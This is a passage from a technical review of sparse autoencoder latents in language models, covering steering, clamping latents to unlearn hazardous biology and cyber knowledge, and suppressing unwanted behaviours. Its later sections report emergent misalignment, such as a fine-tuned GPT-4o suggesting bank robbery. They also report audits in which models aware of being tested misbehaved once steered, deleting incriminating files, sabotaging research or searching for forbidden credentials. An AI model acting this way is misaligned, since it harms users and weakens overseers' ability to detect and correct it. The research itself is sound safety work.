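| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by Arad and colleagues' output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The abstract reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that number is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over using all latents. Dividing one method's scores in the table by the other's gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or 30% on average. Even these figures are probably too high, because Wang and colleagues tried several cut-offs for each dictionary, some of which left only one or two latents, and kept the group that steered best.

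After this selection, τ fell to 0.082, which is not distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues infer that interpretability and usefulness diverge most among the latents that steer best. But they compared the selected latents' steering scores with the interpretability of the whole dictionary, so the result doesn't show that the selected latents' own labels are uninformative. Scores based on a handful of latents are also noisy, which lowers any correlation.

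### What the correlation means for one latent

A correlation between dictionary averages may not hold among the latents within each dictionary. Suppose dictionary A has two latents with interpretability scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and steering scores of 0.1 and 0.3. Dictionary B has two with interpretability scores of 0.7 and 0.5 and steering scores of 0 and 0.2. A has the higher average on both measures, but in each dictionary the latent with the better label is worse for steering. Even if τ were 0.298 among individual latents, the better-labelled of two latents would be the better one for steering only 65% of the time.

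Results for single latents suggest an even weaker relationship. When Wang and colleagues steered with only the most interpretable tenth of latents, the average steering score fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, and rose by 10% on Qwen. One latent for the symbol "pi" in mathematical expressions had a perfect interpretability score but a steering score of zero.

Their examples of the opposite case are less convincing. A latent labelled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts" had an interpretability score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32. Almost any text contains words for actions, so a judge will find this concept with or without steering. The label doesn't describe the activations either. Ten of the 14 passages are random, and if the latent fires on none of them, a judge who always answered "no" would score 0.71, which is higher than the label's 0.57. Subtracting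 the score of unsteered text, as intervention scoring does, would remove most of the credit that vague labels get.

### Latents that read a personality score

An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026 illustrates how a latent can track a trait accurately but be of little use for changing it. The experimenter fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model on conversations whose system prompts stated personality traits as numbers, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. The activations of some latents then had a correlation of around 0.9 with the stated number, but steering with those latents had little or no reliable effect on the model's personality. Steering with a direction computed from the contrast between anxious and calm prompts did change it.

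The latents that followed the number were mostly unrelated to this direction. Their median rank by alignment with it was 7,695th, compared with 70th for latents that distinguished anxious from calm text. The first group probably just responds to digits, so "numbers" or "scores" would have been the right label for it, rather than "neuroticism". The correlation, however high, didn't show which label was right, as expected from the identifiability result described earlier.

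The evidence is thin, however. The second group's alignment is partly built in, because the experimenter found both those latents and the direction by contrasting similar kinds of prompts. More seriously, in a check of 90 responses, the level of neuroticism stated in the prompt had almost no correlation with the level the model expressed (−0.015). If the stated level didn't control the behaviour, there was no reason to expect the latents that detected it to do so. The separation also isn't universal. For refusal, many of the latents that detected harmful prompts were among those most aligned with the direction that controlled refusing.

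### Why the failure rates can't be pooled

The tests in these studies are too different to combine into one average for how often a well-labelled latent lacks the predicted effect, as four results for latents show.

| Study | Latents sampled | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Random, from every layer | Judge matches label to one of three sets of texts | 34% to 50% for ordinary labels in the three groups above |
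| Wang and colleagues | 100 per dictionary, one layer per model | Rating from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency | Averages of 0.13 to 0.17 |
| Cho and colleagues | Tied to a single word | Ablation moves that word's logit by more than 0.1 | 13% for content nouns, 58% for numbers |
| Liu and Deng | With a coherent list of promoted tokens | Larger ablation effect than a control, on the latent's strongest text | 88% to 100% |

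The same latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose removing a latent lowers the logit of its word by 0.05, and removing a control lowers it by 0.02. The latent fails Cho and colleagues' threshold but passes a comparison like Liu and Deng's. It might also pass the three-way test, where the experimenters increase the strength of the intervention until the output has changed by a set amount. Mueller and colleagues would rate the latent lower if it also changed other concepts. None of the four tests in the table measures this directly.

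The studies also differ in whether a wrong label counts as a failure of the latent. A latent counts as inert only if its label fits its activations (the input test) but doesn't match its effect (the output test). Gur-Arieh and colleagues report how many labels passed each test, but not how many passed only the input test. For Llama's MLP latents, 56.4% of ordinary labels passed the input test and 49.6% passed the output test, so the share that passed only the input test could be anywhere from 6.8% to 50.4%.

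## Removing knowledge by clamping latents

If the latents that fire on a subject carry the model's knowledge of it, suppressing them should make the model fail questions on that subject without harming its other abilities. This test is more demanding than making a steered model mention a topic, because the model has to lose many separate facts, including ones nobody looked at when choosing the latents. If a suppressed latent also serves another purpose, scores on other subjects or tasks should fall.

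### The forget set and the retain set

Machine unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. To help choose which latents to clamp, researchers use a forget set, which is text covering what the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text covering what it should keep. They then test the edited model on separate questions.

Most of the SAE work uses WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost all of this knowledge should score about 25% by guessing. Researchers usually measure side effects by the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and by the rise in its loss on ordinary web text.

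A steady MMLU score is reassuring only if some of the tested subjects are close to the forget set. Several studies remove hazardous biology knowledge and check for side effects on US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. A model that had lost nearly all its knowledge of biology could still do well on most of these subjects.

### Zero against negative values

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, made the first systematic attempt at unlearning with latents. They used the chat versions of two small models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B, and the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the model got right in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma-2B. The method has four steps:

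1. Measure how often each latent fires on the forget set and on the retain set, which was text from Wikipedia.
2. Discard latents that fire too often on the retain set, for example on more than 1% of tokens.
3. Rank the others by how often they fire on the forget set, and keep the top few.
4. Run the model, and wherever a chosen latent fires, replace its activation with a fixed negative value.

Their case study was a latent at layer 9 of Gemma-2B that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.9 on the WMDP text and 2.6 on web text. The researchers took one question whose correct answer was A and clamped the latent to a series of values. At zero, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift from A to C, and by about −20 the model gave C more than 0.99. The loss on web text had barely risen by then,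 and MMLU accuracy didn't drop at any value down to −30.

The clamped model was as confident in C as it had been in A before clamping, whereas a model that had simply lost the fact should divide its probability among the options. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying information and exchanging it for something else, and say it isn't clear which is easier or more desirable.

They then clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in Gemma-2-2B and compared the results with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU fine-tunes the model's weights so that its activations on the forget set move towards a random direction while its activations on the retain set stay the same. Clamping lowered the WMDP score about as much as RMU did. It lowered the MMLU score more, but increased the loss on web text less.

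### What the negative values say about use

Clamping to −20 is a much larger edit than ablation. When the latent's activation is 10.9, ablation subtracts 10.9 units of its decoder direction and the clamp subtracts 30.9. When the latent barely fires, ablation subtracts almost nothing, but the clamp still subtracts about 20.

As with other null ablations, the result at zero doesn't show that the latent contributed nothing. Suppose A leads C by 8 logits, and each unit of the latent's activation adds 0.3 to the lead. With an activation of 10, the latent supplies 3 of the 8. Ablation reduces the lead to 5, and A still gets 99.3% of the probability the two answers share. Clamping to −20 instead lowers the original lead by 9, which makes C more likely than A. In this example the model uses the latent, but ablating it barely changes the probabilities. The real case seems to be different, because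 Farrell and colleagues describe A's logit, too, as starting to fall only when the latent is clamped to between −10 and −15. This looks more like the activation plateaus described earlier.

A large negative edit could also work by disrupting the model. To test this, the researchers used the selected latents to determine when to intervene, but clamped random latents instead. In Gemma-2-2B, clamping random latents caused much less forgetting and increased the loss more, so the decoder directions mattered. In Gemma-2B, the random directions worked as well as the selected ones. The case study also used Gemma-2B, although it clamped only one latent.

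Other latents active on the single question had also been clamped, but only biology-related latents caused substantial forgetting with few side effects. Because the other latents also fire on other kinds of text, this comparison changed both where the model was edited and the direction of the edit. The biology latents may have done well mainly because they fire in the right places.

### Clamping only on selected prompts

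Karvonen and colleagues made this procedure one of the tests in SAEBench. They try many settings for each dictionary, keep those with MMLU accuracy above 0.99, and report the lowest WMDP biology score among them. Chanin left this test out of his audit because it requires chat models, so he did not check its reliability as he did for the other scores.

Two studies from 2025 tried to reduce side effects by clamping less often. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods on the base version of Gemma-2-2B. The first, Clamp Prime, clamps a latent only when its activation exceeds a small threshold. The second, Refusal Clamp, clamps a separate latent, labelled as related to refusal, when the activation of any of ten biology latents exceeds the threshold.

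In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) clamp latents only on some prompts, a method they call Dynamic SAE Guardrails. For each prompt, they compute the share of tokens on which at least one selected latent fires. If that share is higher than for 95% of the retain texts, they clamp all the selected latents at every token. Otherwise, they don't intervene.

| Study and method | WMDP biology, before → after | MMLU subjects, before → after |
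|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues: RMU | 58.6% → 31.5% | 57.1% → 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 58.6% → 29.9% | 57.1% → 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 58.6% → 27.2% | 57.1% → 53.5% |
| Muhamed and colleagues: RMU | 100% → 50.0% | 100% → 99.5% |
| Farrell's clamping | 100% → 59.2% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 100% → 29.6% | 100% → 99.3% |

The second study starts at 100% because it counts only questions that the unedited model always got right. For each method, it reports the setting with the lowest WMDP score that kept at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. This partly explains why RMU looks so much weaker there.

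Refusal Clamp had the lowest WMDP score in its study, although it did not clamp any of the biology latents. It set the refusal latent to −500, which should make the model refuse less if the latent's label is correct. Therefore, neither the loss of biology latents nor a rise in refusals can explain the lower score. Under an adversarial attack, this model and the RMU model both produced gibberish. The simplest explanation is that the biology latents detected the questions and the very large edit to the refusal latent then disrupted the model.

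The dynamic guardrails also work largely because they detect which prompts need clamping. When Muhamed and colleagues clamped their latents on every prompt, strong clamping removed the knowledge but also lowered MMLU. Clamping conditionally kept MMLU above 99%. A version with 20 latents chosen only by searching Neuronpedia's labels for "Biology" still beat RMU. The guardrails also worked when the forget and retain sets were closely related. With the Harry Potter books as the forget set and a fan wiki as the retain set, the score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the wiki rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1.

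To justify choosing latents by their squared activations, Muhamed and colleagues prove that, if a latent's effect on the output is linear and the output has noise of variance σ², the expected influence of ablating it is

influence = (‖uⱼ‖² / 2σ²) · E[fⱼ²]

Here uⱼ is the change in the output per unit of activation. An inert latent has uⱼ = 0, so it has no influence however strongly it fires. Taking the ratio of a latent's squared activations on the forget set and the retain set cancels uⱼ. If the latent has any influence, the ratio therefore shows on which set it has more.

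Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a linear classifier on latent activations to recognise when the model was entering a forbidden subject, and then had the system answer "I don't know", without editing any latents. This greatly reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, while the MMLU score stayed within 1% of the original. A good forgetting score with few side effects therefore requires only that the latents track the subject. To show that the model uses them, editing the latents also has to work better than an equally large edit in another direction on the same prompts.

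Image generators show even more clearly that a latent can be good for detecting an object but bad for suppressing it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that latents reliably located objects such as horses, but multiplying those latents by negative numbers pushed the activity outside its normal range and caused severe visual artifacts. They got cleaner images by using the latents only to find the patches that contained the object, then replacing the activity there with activity from other patches of the same image.

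### Training the weights to silence latents

Anyone who has the model's weights can remove a clamp. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes the model until the selected latents stop firing on the forget set. Two other terms in the training loss keep the activity on retain texts and on a few ordinary sentences about the subject close to the original.

Their retain questions are also stricter, because they come from high-school and college biology. On Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 68.3% to 30.9% and accuracy on the school and college questions from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU lowered them to 34.5% and 67.8%. Both methods made the model's writing about biology worse. On a scale from 0 to 2, fluency fell from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP and to 0.56 with RMU.

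This is better evidence of selective forgetting than a steady score in US history, but it is weaker evidence about the latents themselves. Training can silence a latent by removing the information it reads or by moving that information to a direction its encoder doesn't read. It can also change other parts of the model's activity on the forget set. To attribute the forgetting to the chosen latents, one would have to train other copies of the model to silence comparable latents unrelated to biology.

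### Narrower targets

Removing one person's data is a much more specific task than removing a branch of biology. TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, tests the more specific kind of removal. Researchers first fine-tune a model on questions and answers about the authors, then try to make it forget some of the authors. Because all the profiles have the same style and format, few latents fire on only one author.

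In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) attribute part of this problem to the training objective. A dictionary lowers its reconstruction error most by representing whatever makes up the largest part of the activity. In one layer of a Qwen model, they measured the shared background at about 329 times the energy (average squared length) of the facts about one author. At that ratio, capturing 1% more of the background reduces the error over three times as much as capturing all of those facts. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the gap, because they removed the main background directions from the author-related activity before measuring it, but a random split of the same data gave a far smaller ratio.

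Their method, SCALPEL, adds a contrastive term to the training. It makes the latents respond alike to reworded texts about the same author and differently to retain texts and Wikipedia. They score a latent's selectivity as

selectivity = average activation on the author's texts / average activation on the background

Activations here include the length of the decoder direction. For the five best latents per author, the average score was 1.9 with an ordinary SAE, 4.0 with a simple contrastive version and 24.5 with SCALPEL. Suppressing the ordinary SAE's latents substantially damaged the model while removing its knowledge of the authors. On all three small models tested, SCALPEL's trade-off between removing knowledge and damaging the model was close to that of RMU and another fine-tuning method.

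Zehavi and colleagues also suppressed 50 latents one at a time. Suppressing the more selective ones generally removed more of the facts about the target author for the same damage to the rest. Activations predicted effects on average, but individual latents departed from the pattern, which the researchers attribute to the selectivity score not including the decoder direction. The result doesn't carry over to ordinary dictionaries, because SCALPEL's training uses the identity of each author to be forgotten.

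A larger dictionary might also separate the authors better. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents on every layer of four models. They multiplied each selected latent's activation by a factor between 1 and 0.018, with the smallest factor for the latent that most favoured the author, and never used negative values. They measured the rise in loss on the forget set divided by the rise on the retain set. The table also shows the overlap between the latents active on each set, counting only the 2,048 that most favour the author.

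| Model | Loss ratio, 4K → 64K latents | Overlap, 4K → 64K latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 → 2.03 | 0.89 → 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 → 3.48 | 0.97 → 0.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 → 5.52 | 0.90 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 → 6.06 | 0.91 → 0.74 |

Hatua and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries help larger models by separating the two sets. The table supports this only loosely, since overlap fell by about the same amount in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, but the loss ratio rose far less in GPT-2 Medium.

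Reconstruction error may explain part of the gain. The researchers pass on the edited reconstruction without restoring the error, but compare the result with the original model, so the measured increase in loss includes the reconstruction error (see the section on ablation). Suppose suppressing the latents adds 0.10 to the loss on the forget set and 0.01 on the retain set. If a poor reconstruction adds another 0.50 to both, the ratio of the forget-set increase to the retain-set increase is 0.60/0.51, or about 1.2. If a better reconstruction adds only 0.01 to both, the ratio is 0.11/0.02, or 5.5, although the latents are no more selective. GPT-2 Large's ratio of 1.08 with the smallest dictionary looks like what a poor reconstruction would produce. The ratio also doesn't show how much the model forgot.

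### When selection and suppression disagree

*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (Seo and Kim, 2026) shows that suppressing the decoder directions of latents chosen by their activations can remove more from the retain set than from the forget set, even if those latents never fire on the retain set.

Their construction needs only one latent, whose encoder and decoder directions are both the unit vector u. (The difference between the two directions discussed earlier therefore plays no part.) On forget text the activity is a·u, and on retain text it is −b·u, with b larger than a. After the ReLU, the latent's activation is a on forget text and zero on retain text. Selection uses the difference in squared activation:

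a² − 0 = a²

This is positive, so the latent looks like a good choice even though suppressing the direction u can remove more activity from retain text than from forget text. The removed activity has squared length a² in forget text and b² in retain text, so if a is 1 and b is 3, the retain text loses nine times as much.

The example depends on removing the direction everywhere. Farrell's clamp acts only where the latent fires, so it would not affect the retain text. Seo and Kim instead fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct to shrink its activity along the decoder directions of 64 selected latents at each of three layers. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over several steps. They found the mismatch in real activity too. Early and midway through generation, the selected latents had more squared activation on the forget set, but the activity along their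 decoder directions was larger on the retain set. Late in generation, both measures were larger on the forget set.

They also compared the selected latents with two random controls, using WMDP's cybersecurity questions as the target:

| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Decoder directions of random latents | 30.2% | 61.7% |
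| Decoder directions of selected latents | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Suppressing the selected latents caused the most forgetting and also the most damage. It lowered the target score by only 1.2 points more than editing random directions did when the strengths were adjusted so that both edits left MMLU at about 62.7%, and the confidence interval for this difference included zero.

At the suppression strength in the table, most of the apparent forgetting came with empty answers. Of 100 cybersecurity questions, the model left 91 blank with the selected latents suppressed and 90 with random directions suppressed. For 24 of the questions, it still ranked the correct letter above the other three but wrote nothing when asked to answer. A multiple-choice score can't distinguish this failure from lost knowledge. In a later run with a new dictionary and weaker suppression, suppressing the selected latents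 lowered the target score by 2.4 points more than suppressing matched random directions. The MMLU scores were nearly the same, so the choice of latents may have some selective effect. But the share of valid answers also fell further, to 72%, compared with 88% for the random directions.

### Deleted or hidden

Clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so the model regains its knowledge as soon as the clamp is removed. For methods that change the weights, it's harder to tell whether the knowledge is gone. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) define deletion as removing a class's representation from every layer, and suppression as hiding it at the output while it remains inside the model. They tested twelve unlearning methods on an image classifier that had to forget one of its ten classes.

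The researchers first found 20 or 40 latents that fired mainly on the class. Setting these latents to zero lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point. Negative values weren't needed, so this is much stronger evidence that a model relies on a set of latents than any result from negative clamping. It may have worked better because the classes are few and distinct, and because the researchers zeroed the latents together.

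They then moved the unlearned model's activations on these latents towards the original model's activations for the same image, by ten times the difference between the two. For eight of the twelve unlearning methods, this raised accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% at one or more of the layers tested. One of the eight was fine-tuning the pretrained network again on only the other nine classes. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress knowledge rather than delete it, and that features learned in pretraining survive even this retraining.

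The test doesn't fully support the first conclusion. The original model has already recognised the image, and the edit inserts the result into the unlearned model at ten times its original strength. A successful restoration therefore shows that the unlearned model's later layers can still turn those directions into the right answer, but not that its earlier layers still recognise the class.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) avoid this problem by using a toy network whose features they know. The network compresses 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstructs them, with features A and B in opposite directions. They trained it to stop reporting B. When training could change only the output stage, B's output fell to almost zero, but restoring a single offset to its old value recovered much of the network's ability to detect B. Another edit also raised B's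 output, but that output responded more to A than to B. Tests of recovery therefore also need inputs that lack the target feature.

When the earlier stage could change too, the same offset no longer helped, and a linear probe could barely detect B. Training only the other outputs weakened B's signal because it interfered with theirs. A more flexible probe could still detect B, though much less well than before, and adding a little noise made B undetectable to that probe too. So failing to restore a feature, or to find it with a linear probe, doesn't prove that it was deleted.

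Relearning tests have a similar weakness. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned several protected models on the WMDP biology questions. The RMU model's score rose quickly, and the dynamic guardrails delayed the rise but didn't prevent it. But training on the test questions also teaches the answers, so a rising score doesn't show that the old knowledge was still there.

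## Removing unwanted behaviours by suppressing latents

To remove a behaviour, researchers have to change what a model tends to do without removing what it knows. For example, a model should still be able to explain what a Ponzi scheme is, but it shouldn't suggest starting one to a user who needs money. Researchers can't score a tendency like this against a list of correct answers, so they usually sample many responses and have another language model judge how many show the behaviour.

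A drop in unwanted behaviour can be misleading, because damaging the model can also cause one. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are harmful, and suppressing a latent turns a random half of the answers into gibberish. About 10 answers are then harmful, but they still make up about 20% of the readable ones.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues studied a behaviour they could measure without a judge, a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained a linear classifier on the activity of Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

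1. Search for the circuit of latents that affects the classifier's output on the training biographies. This gave 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
2. Look up each latent on Neuronpedia and decide whether it is relevant to profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 and 43 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
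4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with those latents still ablated.

The table shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's profession and how often it matched their gender. A classifier that ignores gender should match it about 50% of the time.

| Method | Pythia: profession / gender | Gemma: profession / gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% / 87.4% | 67.7% / 81.9% |
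| Random latents ablated | 61.8% / 87.5% | 67.3% / 82.3% |
| Neurons ablated, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% / 73.2% | 65.1% / 84.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% / 60.1% | 90.2% / 50.1% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% / 54.0% | 76.0% / 51.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% / 52.0% | 95.0% / 52.4% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% / 49.4% | 95.0% / 50.6% |

With retraining, SHIFT did as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used only biased data. Without retraining, it did worse on Gemma than concept bottleneck probing, which uses no SAE and classifies a text only by how closely it matches a list of concepts.

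SHIFT tests both whether the latents' labels are right and whether the classifier uses the latents. If the latents labelled as irrelevant had carried information about profession, removing them would have made the classifier worse at its task. If the classifier had not used them, its answers would still have matched gender after the removal. The design also deals with the problem of the "doctor" and "male" neuron from the first section, because the test data includes male nurses and female professors, which make it possible to tell which label is right when the training data can't.

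The labels mattered less than this suggests, because Marks and colleagues removed nearly the whole circuit. Any choice of 43 latents from Gemma's 46 would have included at least 40 of those they removed, so even useless labels might have given a similar result. For Pythia, an equally large choice would have included at least 43 of the 55 removed. The table's comparison with random latents doesn't rule this out, because a randomly chosen latent is seldom active on a given text. A stricter test would compare small groups of latents from the same circuit, some labelled relevant and some irrelevant.

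### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

A language model's misbehaviour is often much less well defined than a classifier's. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, makes it malicious on unrelated topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this in OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

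To find the latents involved, they trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then measured each latent's average activation on 44 questions unrelated to the training data, and compared the averages before and after fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases, steered the original GPT-4o with each, and took the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of these, they chose the highest steering strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They then studied the ten latents with the strongest effects.

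The strongest, latent 10, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and Wang and colleagues labelled it "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model made it answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Some of the misaligned steered answers were also incoherent or ended abruptly.

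Latent 10 is evidently only part of the explanation. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. No single latent produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models.

Some evidence doesn't depend on steered answers. Adding latent 10's direction to the original GPT-4o made it better at predicting the text of every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting nearly all the good-advice ones. Fine-tuning rewards better predictions, so training on bad advice should strengthen this latent. But a stronger activation doesn't always change behaviour. When only 5% of the training data was bad, latent 10 was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues suggest using the latent as an early warning, which would work even if it only tracked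 misalignment without causing it.

Fine-tuning repaired the insecure-code model without a dictionary. Training on about 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score to almost zero, and training on a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%.

The steering results also hold in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering four open-weight models with single latents caused misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones to nearly their original rates.

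### Choosing latents by attribution

The latents whose activations rise most during fine-tuning need not be the ones that cause the new behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution instead. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt from one misaligned model, one harmful and one acceptable. For each latent, they estimated how much the activity along its decoder direction favoured the harmful answer. (The estimate ignores the encoder, so it strictly concerns the direction and not the latent's firing.)

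Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered with the top 100 latents from each ranking. More of the latents chosen by attribution could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second behaviour, inappropriately validating a user's beliefs. For both behaviours, they also showed the typical range of effects from random latents, which helps in judging how unusual a strong effect is.

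One latent ranked first for both behaviours. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. A language model described its top-activating texts as long-form political argumentation, but the steered answers as provocative and aggressive. Someone reading only the first description would have had little reason to suspect that the latent affected either behaviour. Suppressing it would be a poor way to remove just one of the two.

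### Restoring latents that fine-tuning weakened

Bad-advice training also makes some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an experiment that strengthened these latents again. The most effective one is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested. The other latents that restored good behaviour made answers less coherent.

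Suppressing many of these latents in the original GPT-4o caused little misalignment. OpenAI interprets them as protective, in contrast to the persona latents that drive misalignment. Strengthening the best latent may instead impose a neutral, practical tone that makes the model less likely to play a villain. Either way, strengthening these latents is enough to restore good behaviour, but many of them don't seem individually necessary for it in the original model.

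### Robots that act as if they were holding something

Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a failure they call state hallucination, in which the robot closes its gripper on empty air and may then carry on as if it were holding the object. A simulator can detect this failure directly by tracking where the object is.

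They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on the models' activity at image positions. They then looked for latents that, in particular regions of the image, fired more strongly on runs that failed with a hallucination than on runs that succeeded or failed in another way. For each model, they picked five latent-region pairs to suppress and five pairs associated with success to strengthen. They fine-tuned the model, rather than clamping the latents, to lower the activations of the first five pairs on failed runs and raise those of the other five on successful runs.

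As a baseline, they used gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the actions from hallucinated failures less likely.

| Model and benchmark | Method | Runs with a hallucination | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | Original | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| | Gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| | Latent-guided training | 44.0% | 58.0% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | Original | 40.0% | 41.9% |
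| | Gradient ascent | 60.0% | 4.8% |
| | Latent-guided training | 22.9% | 54.3% |

General damage to the model can't explain this improvement, because the robots completed more tasks. In 50 runs on a real robot arm, failures involving a hallucination also fell by 22 percentage points.

It's less clear that the chosen latents were responsible. Training without the strengthening term still lowered the average hallucination rate from 55.0% to 36.8%, compared with 33.5% for the full method, so suppression accounts for most of the gain. But Lee and colleagues don't report silencing random or matched latents for comparison. Choosing targets from activations averaged over the whole image lowered the rate only to 45.8%, which shows that the choice matters, though even this poorer choice helped. Gradient ascent is a weak baseline because it nearly destroyed the models, and ordinary fine-tuning on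 successful runs would be a better one. As with unlearning, the training may also have hidden the information from the dictionary without deleting it.

### Audits by an AI developer

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes suppressing latents to find out whether the model's good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. In 100 scenarios that gave it an opportunity for misconduct, the model never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that it was being tested. The researchers then steered separately against each of ten latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and each of four directions computed from contrasting prompts.

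Each of these edits made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Steering ten random latents with edits of the same size reduced mentions of testing less and caused no misaligned actions, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the result. The effect also varied by scenario, with misaligned actions rising from zero to a few percent in a test of research sabotage but staying at zero in one involving financial crimes.

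Anthropic considered other explanations for the effect, including that the edit had impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the edited model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when the unedited model misbehaves. The directions may also have carried information about ethics, although their labels suggested only testing. To check whether the latents mattered without steering, the researchers looked at how their activations varied naturally in an earlier version of the model. When that model didn't mention testing, the activations of four of the latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The evidence that the model relies on these latents is therefore much weaker than the evidence that steering with them can change its behaviour.

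A later audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, shows why latents should be steered in both directions. Anthropic steered with a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" on a transcript in which the model had searched for credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Suppressing the latent made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue and flagged the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the unwanted action and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. As with the self-disclaimer latent discussed earlier, its label would seem wrong if only strong positive steering were tested.

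The same audit found no clear correlation between latents' steering effects and how much their activations had changed during post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's first search for persona latents began by looking at such changes. This approach seems to work after a short fine-tuning on one kind of bad data, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing expected it to find fewer relevant latents after broader training.

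### Controls for a convincing removal

As in the earlier tests, control latents should receive an edit of the same size as the latents under test. For ablation, they should also fire about as often and as strongly on the test prompts. If a method removes several directions at once, the control must remove the same number. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a random control of the same rank (number of dimensions) as mandatory in its experiments, because it attributes failures reported in earlier papers to superposition.

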